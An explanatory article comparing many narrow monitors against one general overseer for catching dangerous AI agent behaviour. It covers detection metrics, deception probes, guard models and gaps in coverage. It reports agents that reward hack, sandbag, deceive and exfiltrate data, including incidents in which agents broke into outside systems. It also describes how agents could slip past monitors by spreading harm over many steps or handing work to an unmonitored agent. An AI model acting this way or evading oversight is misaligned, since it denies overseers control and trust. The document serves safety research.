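# Many narrow monitors or one general overseer for detecting dangerous AI behaviour

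## The two designs and how a monitor is scored

AI monitoring means watching what an AI system does while it runs, so that a person or program can step in before it causes harm. Developers use it mostly on agents, which are language models that run in a loop. At each step, an agent reads everything that has happened so far, then either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line. The tool's output becomes part of what the agent reads next. An agent can run for hours with nobody checking the individual steps, so the developer passes the record of its work, called the transcript, to a monitor. A monitor is a program or model that reads another model's behaviour and scores how dangerous it looks.

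Each kind of dangerous behaviour is called a hazard. An agent might send data or model weights out without permission (exfiltration), mislead the people it works for (deception) or quietly spoil the work they gave it (sabotage). It might also cheat to score well on a task (reward hacking). In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), they were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

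Most monitors of agents are now language models themselves. Typically, one frontier agent watches another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Inside AI companies, such monitors have become the main way to oversee agents at work, as monika_j and Hobbhahn wrote in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026).

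A developer who wants to watch for all these hazards can build many narrow monitors, each of which looks for one named hazard, or a general overseer, which is a single monitor instructed to detect any dangerous behaviour. Comparing the two designs requires some vocabulary, because a monitor can score very well on a benchmark and still be nearly useless on real traffic.

### What a monitor can read

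Suppose an agent is asked to tidy a customer database, and it also uploads a copy to an outside address. Evidence of this might appear in three places. The first is the transcript, which records the upload command as an action. The second is the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts or answers, where it may have planned the upload. The third is its activations, the lists of numbers inside its network as it works, which may carry traces of the plan even if no text does. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text.

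Written reasoning is currently the richest of these sources. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, ranks the sources similarly. It treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, which works where the harmful act is plainly incriminating, and notes that simple probes have begun to enter production.

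The advantage of reading a model's reasoning may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports how well models solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that models become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they grow more capable.

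### From a score to an alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor into three parts. The view is the part of the transcript the monitor receives. The cadence is the set of messages at which it gives a verdict. The third part is the function that turns the view into a suspicion score. In the paper's tests, this score runs from 1 to 10 and averages several samples from the same model. The operator picks a threshold, and the first message whose score reaches it triggers the alarm.

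Two rates measure how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Some papers report a miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Both rates also depend on what counts as one case. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a harmless run, so a monitor that scores every step has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long run than on a short one.

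*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off between monitors. Among the 22 general language models it tested as monitors, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false-alarm rate. But many of the models were worse than another model on both measures, so choosing a better monitor can improve both rates at once, which moving an existing monitor's threshold cannot do.

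The AUC ("area under the curve") is a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random dangerous transcript above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor gives two dangerous transcripts scores of 9 and 6, and four harmless ones 7, 3, 2 and 1. The dangerous transcript scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one dangerous and one harmless transcript, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. With the threshold at 8, the monitor catches one of the two dangerous transcripts and raises no false alarms. With the threshold at 6, it catches both and flags one of the four harmless ones.

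AUC can vary widely, even among monitors of the same general kind. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack in which a tool result such as an email contains a hidden instruction that the agent then obeys. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, barely above chance.

However, AUC is an imperfect guide to deployment because it averages over every possible threshold, while an operator uses only one. For example, two monitors could both have an AUC of 0.9. The first scores 90% of dangerous cases above every harmless case and the other 10% below every harmless case. The second gives all dangerous cases the same score, above 90% of the harmless cases and below the other 10%. If the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the first monitor catches 90% of the dangerous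 cases and the second catches none.

The alarm budget is the largest share of harmless traffic that the operator can tolerate having flagged. It usually depends on how much time people have to review alarms. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes a common test protocol in which a weaker but trusted model rates an agent's actions and people audit the ones with the highest ratings. People can audit only a small share, so the monitor is useful only if it rates attacking agents above almost all honest ones. The figure that matters is therefore the detection rate at a stated alarm budget, which Pramod and colleagues report for a budget of 10%.

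None of these measures accounts for when the alarm was raised. In one of the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues examined, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. An ordinary detection rate would give full credit for a flag at message 1, before the agent had done anything wrong, or at message 71, after the theft. In attacks of this sort, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. All the researchers' monitors did poorly on these attacks when credited only for alarms between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm.

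### Rare dangers and false alarms

A 10% budget is workable on a benchmark but would be unworkable on real traffic, where dangerous behaviour is presumably rare. Many far stricter budgets would be unworkable there too.

A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate might screen 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are dangerous. It would flag 80 of the dangerous transcripts and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Reviewers would receive 10,079 alarms, of which about 0.8% would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours, and the reviewers would not see the other 20 dangerous transcripts.

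In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are dangerous (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats the problem under the name of the base-rate trap. When π is tiny, the false-alarm rate dominates the result. Raising the detection rate in the example from 80% to a perfect 100% lifts the share of real alarms only from 0.8% to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate does far more:

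| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |

The table holds detection at 80% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they would in practice. An operator would get from the second row to the fourth by raising the threshold, which would probably push detection below 80%.

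Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a high proportion of dangerous cases. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 samples of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart. With the same two rates, the monitor from the example would flag 1,204 of the misbehaviour samples and about 15 of the harmless ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be real. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular summary of classifier performance, because it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases in the test set.

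### How many monitors, and how narrow

Choosing between many narrow monitors and one general overseer involves deciding both how many monitors to use and how much each one looks for. These decisions are separate, so it is also possible to use one narrow monitor or many general ones.

The simplest design is a single narrow monitor. A company that ran only an activation probe for reward hacking, like those Goodfire built, would learn about cheating but not about other dangerous behaviour, such as theft.

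Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can each use a single broad monitor. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* describes Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, in which a separate model approves or blocks an action before it runs, so that a person doesn't have to.

One example of the many-monitَors design comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which proposes that organisations give up on a universal deception detector and match separate probes to the types of deception that worry them. "Narrow" is a matter of degree, since a general deception probe is narrower than a general overseer but broader than a probe for one type of deception.

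The fourth combination, many broad monitors, gets less attention. An operator could send every transcript to three of the general models that Yang and colleagues tested, ask each whether anything is wrong, and take a vote. Pramod and colleagues average several samples from one model, which is a weak version of the same idea.

Real deployments can mix these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for example, lists layers of probes, model reviewers and investigating agents. But we need the four-way split to interpret the evidence. If ten narrow monitors beat one general overseer, the gain might come from their narrowness or their number, and finding out which requires comparing them with ten broad monitors or one narrow one.

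Several monitors can also either duplicate one another's work or divide it. Redundant monitors do the same job, such as three separately built exfiltration monitors, so one can catch what another misses. Under a division of labour, each monitor covers a different hazard, such as exfiltration, deception or sabotage. An operator with three monitors divided this way has only one for each hazard, so if the exfiltration monitor misses a theft, the sabotage monitor can't be relied on to catch it.

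In practice the distinction is less clear, because one episode can involve several hazards. If an agent copies out a database and then lies about it in its report, the deception monitor may also catch it. A set of narrow monitors provides more of this accidental redundancy when dangerous acts often occur together, and none when an agent steals without lying.

A single model with one output per hazard sits between the two designs. It reads the transcript once and returns separate scores for exfiltration, deception, sabotage and so on. The operator can give each score its own threshold, as with narrow monitors. But all the scores come from the same network and the same reading of the transcript, so if the model fails to understand something, every score can be wrong at once. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, are similar classifiers that read a written safety policy and answer "safe"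 or "unsafe". Pramod and colleagues note that guard models often depend heavily on the particular list of categories they use.

### The argument for many narrow monitors

The case for the first design rests on five premises.

1. A specialist detects its own hazard better than a general overseer does.
2. Developers can list the hazards that matter, and so can build a monitor for each.
3. Different monitors miss different cases.
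4. An operator can merge the monitors' alarms without swamping the reviewers.
5. An agent that tries to avoid detection finds many monitors harder to pass than one.

If all five hold, then for the same alarm budget a set of narrow monitors will catch more dangerous behaviour than one general overseer.

The first premise is intuitive. "Did this agent send data somewhere it should not have?" is an easier question than "did this agent do anything dangerous?", and a developer can collect examples for it, choose what the monitor sees to suit it, and tune a threshold for it alone. The second premise is needed to extend that advantage to every hazard, because a hazard that nobody listed has no specialist monitor.

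The third is about redundancy. Two monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous cases will both miss only 4% of them if their errors are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same cases, they jointly miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. The multiplication also assumes that both monitors look for the same hazard, so it doesn't apply to a set in which each monitor covers a different one.

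The fourth premise is a condition on the others. False alarms tend to grow with the number of monitors, and if the total exceeds the budget, the operator has to raise thresholds until it fits, which loses some of the detection gained through specialisation and redundancy. The fifth premise concerns an agent that knows or guesses it is being monitored. Such an agent can get past a single monitor by making its behaviour look harmless in one way, but with twenty monitors the same behaviour has to pass all of them, and a disguise that gets past one may set off another.

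The premises can fail separately. If the list of hazards is incomplete, narrow monitors may still be the best protection against the hazards on it. If specialists are no better than generalists, the argument supports having many monitors but not making them narrow.

### The case for a general overseer

The opposing case takes the same form.

1. A capable general model detects each hazard at least as well as a specialist does.
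2. Nobody can list the hazards in advance, and a monitor that looks for any dangerous behaviour can flag one that no one has named.
3. Separately built monitors tend to miss the same cases, so adding more of them gains little.
4. One score with one threshold is easier to keep within an alarm budget than many are.
5. An agent can slip between narrow monitors more easily than it can get past one strong overseer that sees everything it does.

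The first of these rests on the idea that telling danger from ordinary work mostly requires understanding the work. An upload to an outside server may be theft or a backup the user asked for, and knowing a lot about exfiltration is not enough to tell which. If so, general ability should matter more than specialisation. OpenAI found in its 2025 evaluations that larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, and that reasoning models monitored better at higher reasoning effort.

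Pramod and colleagues state that the full set of harmful intents is "unknowable in advance", so any written safety specification is incomplete. They are warning that benchmark results overstate real safety. Advocates of a general overseer can use the same argument, but their overseer also works from written instructions about what counts as dangerous.

The third premise contradicts its counterpart on the other side, and we can settle the disagreement by measuring whether monitors' errors overlap heavily. The fourth again concerns the reviewers' time. With a single score, the operator can rank all the traffic from most to least suspicious and read down the list until the time runs out. To rank traffic using twenty monitors, someone must first decide how a 7 for deception compares with a 7 for sabotage.

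The fifth premise is based on attacks in which no single step looks bad. If an agent spreads a harmful project over many small actions, each action may fall below every narrow monitor's threshold, while a reader of the whole transcript could recognise the project. This advantage comes partly from how much of the transcript a monitor sees, and a developer could show the whole transcript to narrow monitors as well.

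Both cases also leave open how much compute the monitoring may use and how much it may slow the agent down. OpenAI puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A monitor that must approve each action before it runs also slows the agent down. A fair comparison would hold compute and delay equal, along with the alarm budget. That could mean comparing a dozen probes that each use little compute with a single call to a large model.

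## Does a monitor built for one hazard detect it better?

The case for narrow monitors starts from the premise that a monitor built for one hazard detects it better than a general overseer does. Activation probes for deception are a good way to test this premise, because researchers can train dozens of them on the same model by the same procedure and change only the kind of deception each one targets. This is much harder to do when every monitor is a whole language model.

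### How to train a deception probe

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues use a four-step procedure that builds on 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

1. The researchers take a short factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. A training set holds about 200 such statements, some true and some false.
2. They write the statement into two chats as the model's answer. One chat opens with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
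3. They run the model on both chats and record its activations at one layer of the network, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer except the last five.
4. They average the activations for each answer, label the result honest or deceptive, and fit a logistic regression to the labelled examples.

A logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of averaged activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Fitting means finding the weights that give deceptive chats high scores and honest chats low ones. The operator can then apply the same weights to the activations behind any new answer.

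Both chats contain an identical answer, so the probe can't use its text to tell them apart. Leaving out the last five tokens also stops the probe from relying on whether the statement is true, since the recording ends around "The blue whale is the", before the model reaches "largest" or "smallest". The remaining difference is the trace the opening instruction leaves in the activations, which the researchers interpret as an intention to deceive.

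To build a specialist probe, the researchers change the pair of instructions. For a concealment probe, one instruction is to be open about the basis for claims and the other is to hide it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such pairs for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. It also wrote 34 differently worded pairs for the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking.

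The researchers then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and the facts for 2.5%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. A developer who wants a better probe of this kind should therefore work on the instructions before collecting more facts. But these results aren't yet evidence for specialist monitors, because some of the variation may only reflect the difference between good and bad wordings.

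### Matched probes against a single probe

The main comparison used Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets of the model's own answers. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and covered tasks such as doubling down on a lie or writing disinformation. In the other five, the model lied to prevent harm, followed a plain instruction to deceive, tried to persuade a user, deliberately underperformed on a capability test (sandbagging) or played a part in a fictional scenario.

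The baseline probe, with the default honest and deceptive instructions, had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues instead took the best of the type-specific probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. The gain varied enormously:

| Dataset | Baseline probe | Best-matched probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
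| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.108 |

A specialist did not improve on the baseline where the baseline was already nearly perfect. The largest gain came on a dataset where the baseline probe did worse than guessing. Its AUC of 0.374 means it tended to score honest answers above deceptive ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.626, so much of the specialist's gain on that dataset comes from scoring deceptive answers above honest ones.

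In one of the baseline's errors, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies scored it as honest. The researchers suspect that the baseline partly reacts to answers that conflict with the assigned role, as this one did.

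However, 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers ran all the type-specific probes on each dataset and reported whichever did best. An operator couldn't choose a probe this way without already knowing which answers were deceptive. Choosing the probe after seeing the scores also lets chance inflate the result. The fictional-scenario dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, and an AUC of around 0.7 measured on so few has a standard error of about 0.07. The highest score among sixteen equally good probes would therefore overstate how good they are. The researchers chose the best single probe on 150 held-out samples from three of the datasets, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

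Two further tests show that luck doesn't fully explain the result. In one, the researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best specialist probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. An operator could choose a probe this way, but only with labelled examples of the kind of deception it needs to detect.

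The other test matched a probe to each dataset in advance. The researchers built sixteen synthetic datasets, one for each type of deception, by prompting the model to use or avoid that type. The matched probe beat the baseline in 12 of the 16 cases and ranked among the top three specialists in 8, where chance would give about 3. So naming the type beforehand helps. In the other eight cases, though, at least three probes built for other types did better than the matched one.

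This is less strange than it sounds, because the sixteen probes overlap in what they measure. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so installing all six would be closer to having one monitor than six.

Specialised probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20% did far better, reaching an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Training on examples that closely resemble the target helped much more than naming the right type of deception, but these probes may have learned quirks of their datasets that won't appear elsewhere.

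A high AUC does not guarantee that a monitor will catch most deceptive runs at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in agents that use tools. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979 on real agent runs. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn, but only 18.9% at 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% at the 2% rate. The narrow probe scored higher, but it had an easier task because the combined detector also had to find concealment and equivocation.

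### Knowing which specialist to use

To choose the right matched probe, an operator must already know what type of deception is taking place, and would then have little need for a detector.

Natarajan and colleagues advise building probes only for the most threatening kinds of deception. That works for a developer whose main worry is, say, a model that hides its abilities during tests, but not for one who wants to catch any deception at all. The second developer can run every specialized probe on every transcript and merge the alarms, which produces some additional false alarms, or can use a router, a program that selects which probe to run on each transcript.

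A router can send a case to the wrong specialist. Suppose that, with the same limit on alarms, the right specialist catches 80% of dangerous cases, the wrong specialist 40% and a generalist 65%. If the router picks correctly with probability r, the routed system catches 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) of them, which beats the generalist only if r is above 62.5%. The router has to be more accurate if the specialists are weaker outside their own field.

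Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a router and a judge together. Their monitor is a small language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reads a transcript along with short descriptions of the policies in a library, requests the full text of those that seem to apply, and then labels the transcript safe or unsafe. After training, it requested around three policies per transcript, so it didn't have to choose only one, and the right policy was among them about 98.5% of the time.

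The routing helped a little, raising the average F1 score on six benchmarks of agent safety from 85.83 without policy selection to 88.15 with the full system. The same model had scored 58.47 before this training, so most of the improvement came from training on examples of agents behaving safely and unsafely. Enlarging the library from 10 policies to 40 raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, even though the right policy became slightly harder to find. Going from 40 to 50 added nothing.

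This router's task was easier than routing for deception would be. Jiang and colleagues sorted their policies by the operation the agent performs, and one policy covers all the risks of that operation. The transcript shows which tool the agent is using and on what. It is much harder to tell whether the agent is concealing something or merely exaggerating, and a deceptive agent has a reason to keep it that way. Specialist monitors therefore seem most practical where some visible feature of the work shows which one to consult.

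### Detectors for cheating and for nuclear weapons

Other developers avoid routing by choosing one hazard and running its detector on all the traffic they want to check. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, did this for reward hacking. Its researchers found their signal using difference in means, an even simpler method than logistic regression. The method averages a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples, here simple synthetic pieces of code, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and a monitor can score new activations by how far they lie along it.

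A direction found this way could easily reflect an incidental feature of the examples. To check, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test instead of in actual use, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages share little with the training code except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction represents that idea.

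The probes caught cases of reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. A probe is worth adding if it catches what another monitor misses, but showing that it is the better detector would also require counting the cases that only the chain-of-thought monitor caught and comparing false alarms.

Reward hacking is also unusually easy to monitor because it is so common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. In the earlier example, only 0.8% of the monitor's alarms were correct. At a base rate of 50%, almost 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

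Requests for help with nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Anthropic built a classifier for them with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The partnership had lasted more than a year when Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on it. NNSA staff attacked Claude models in a secure environment to see what they would reveal, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. In a test on synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

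A monitor that raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is f, the chance that all n prompts pass without an alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, f ≈ 3/n.

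FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly and missed 5.2% of the dangerous ones. Because it raised no false alarms, the 3.8% it labelled wrongly must all be missed dangerous prompts. Dangerous prompts therefore made up about 3.8/5.2, or 73%, of the test, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in 300. With so few, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/80, or nearly 4%, compared with 1% if 300 had been harmless. A test that could put the rate below 0.01% would need 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

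The rule also depends on the test prompts resembling real traffic, and here they didn't entirely. After the classifier was deployed on a share of Claude's conversations, it flagged some that were about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

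The knowledge behind this specialist sets it apart. A private company couldn't easily have written the NNSA's list of warning signs, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. But the list is text, so a capable general model could read it too. Anthropic's test doesn't compare the classifier with a general model given the same list, so it doesn't show how much of the performance came from the list and how much from having a separate classifier.

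### Models that judge by a written policy

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models released by OpenAI that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. An ordinary safety classifier infers the boundary from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, and isn't given the policy itself. With the OpenAI models, a developer can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

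Such a model is a narrow monitor when given only a policy on nuclear weapons, and comes close to a general overseer when given all of a company's policies at once. The cleanest test of the first premise would be to run one model both ways and compare the results.

OpenAI tested only the harder way in its internal evaluation, supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model's labels were right for every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the general model from which the larger safeguard was made. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right in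 only 48% of cases. Still, training a model to apply policies clearly helped, enough for a small model to outscore GPT-5, a much stronger general model.

The same report acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat the policy-reading models, and OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. A company can collect that many examples of common abuses, but it has to invent most of its examples of sabotage by an AI agent.

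Elsewhere, general models have beaten dedicated safety models. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether monitors could recognise unsafe instructions in professional work. General models prompted to act as judges were much more accurate than two dedicated models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. *SafePro* attributes the gap to missing knowledge of the professions. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had average F1 scores of 84.17 and 83.12, while the best of nine existing guard models scored 79.69.

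These results are only partly evidence against narrow monitors. Most guard models specialise in judging safety but cover many hazards, so they count as broad here. They are also small, and would probably perform worse than a frontier model at most tasks. Size alone doesn't determine performance, though. Jiang and colleagues' own monitor, with 4 billion parameters and suitable training, beat both general models on average.

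Specialised training can also make a monitor worse at following instructions. *LPG* (2026) gave monitors a policy and a sample that violated it, then deleted only the rule the sample broke, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. A small general model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model specialised in applying policies, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned what unsafe content usually looks like and kept flagging it even when the policy no longer prohibited it. That may do little harm if the hazard never changes, but it undermines the idea of turning one trained guard into many specialists by giving it different policies.

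### When a stronger general model closes the gap

A specialist monitor has an advantage partly because it answers an easier question, and a stronger model needs less help of that kind. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared five ways of judging an agent's behaviour, using five monitor models on two types of task. Some methods interrogated the agent and others staged a debate about what it had done. No method was best in every case. GPT-5 did well by judging the agent directly. "Blind debate", in which the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and not the agent's transcript, raised the older GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. On reward-hacking tasks, showing the judge more could make it less accurate, because the agent's reasoning misled it.

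So a method that helps a weak monitor may not help a better one. But the weakest monitors don't necessarily gain most, since GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model the paper names, improved less than stronger models with every method. The choice of model may hardly matter among models of similar strength. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors and found no significant difference between them.

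Probes show a similar pattern. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained broad probes to detect any statement a model believes to be false. They used about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of data, including deception games, lies under pressure and false reports about tool use. To use such a probe to monitor for sabotage, they stopped the agent after each tool call and inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's answer and compared the probe's scores for the two, because "No" is a lie if the agent has been working on a hidden task.

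The wording of that question is a form of specialisation, and it mattered much less in larger models. Changing the question moved a probe's AUC by as much as 0.33 on the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models in the same family with 9 billion or more. A narrow question was still necessary in one set of tests with long agent runs, where the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms.

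On SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which agents pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work, the best of these broad probes reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the difference was much larger than the AUCs suggest. On the agent where the gap was widest, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agent's chain of thought, which is usually their best evidence. Some of the strongest commercial models also did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

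The broad probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained kept improving as the researchers added data, with no sign of levelling off. This casts some doubt on the conclusion that deception needs many separate probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained each of their probes on about 200 simple facts and ran the comparison on a 9-billion-parameter model. Perhaps a probe trained on so few examples can learn only one kind of deception, while one trained on hundreds of times more can learn what the kinds have in common. But Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their broad probes with text monitors, and narrow probes trained on as many examples might do better still. The broad probes also cover only known falsehoods, so they aren't designed to detect an agent that misleads people with true statements.

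A more capable monitor still can't use evidence it never receives. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. No reader, however intelligent, could tell them apart from the text, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. The probe's advantage comes from access to the activations, which both broad and narrow probes have. Similarly, a general model lacks secret knowledge, such as the NNSA's, until someone supplies it.

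A stronger overseer may also be too expensive to use everywhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes cost orders of magnitude less to run than the text monitors they outperformed. In their tests on long runs, the probes scored every step, while the Kimi K3 monitor scored every fourth. A monitor that scores every fourth step can detect a theft up to three steps late, when the data may already be gone.

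## Coverage: what no monitor is looking for or able to see

Narrow monitors can outperform a general overseer only on hazards that somebody thought to build them for, so the case for them depends on its second premise, that developers can list the hazards that matter. Coverage is the share of dangerous behaviour that some monitor looks for and can see. A set of monitors with coverage c and detection rate d on the behaviour it covers catches c × d of all dangerous behaviour.

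In the earlier router example, the right specialist caught 80% of dangerous cases and a generalist caught 65%. If the generalist does equally well on every hazard, the specialists catch more only when their list covers over 81% of dangerous behaviour (0.65 / 0.8). A generalist probably does worse on hazards that nobody has thought of. If it catches only 40% of those, the specialists catch more once their list covers over about 73%. An operator can't easily find out whether its list covers enough, because nobody can count the dangerous behaviour that no monitor has caught.

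Coverage can fail in four ways. The examples below involve an agent working on a customer database at a company that has monitors for exfiltration, deception and sabotage.

| Gap | Example | Would a general overseer close it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard is missing from the list | The agent gives itself an administrator's account, which none of the monitors looks for | Often |
| A definition is too tight | The agent truthfully reports that the database is on the company's server, but leaves out the second copy elsewhere. The deception monitor looks only for false statements | Often, if it has the relevant facts |
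| Harm is visible only across many steps | The agent copies out a few records a day, and each copy looks routine | Only if it also sees and remembers enough |
| No monitor reads the traffic | The agent passes the job to a second agent, whose log goes to no monitor | No |

### Hazards missing from the list

Developers usually draw up their lists by threat modelling, or working out who or what might cause harm and how. Anthropic defines the threats that more capable models could create in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tests its safeguards against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" in its argument about misaligned models.

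In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security exercises that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet. Each exercise required the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic acknowledged that its testing had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

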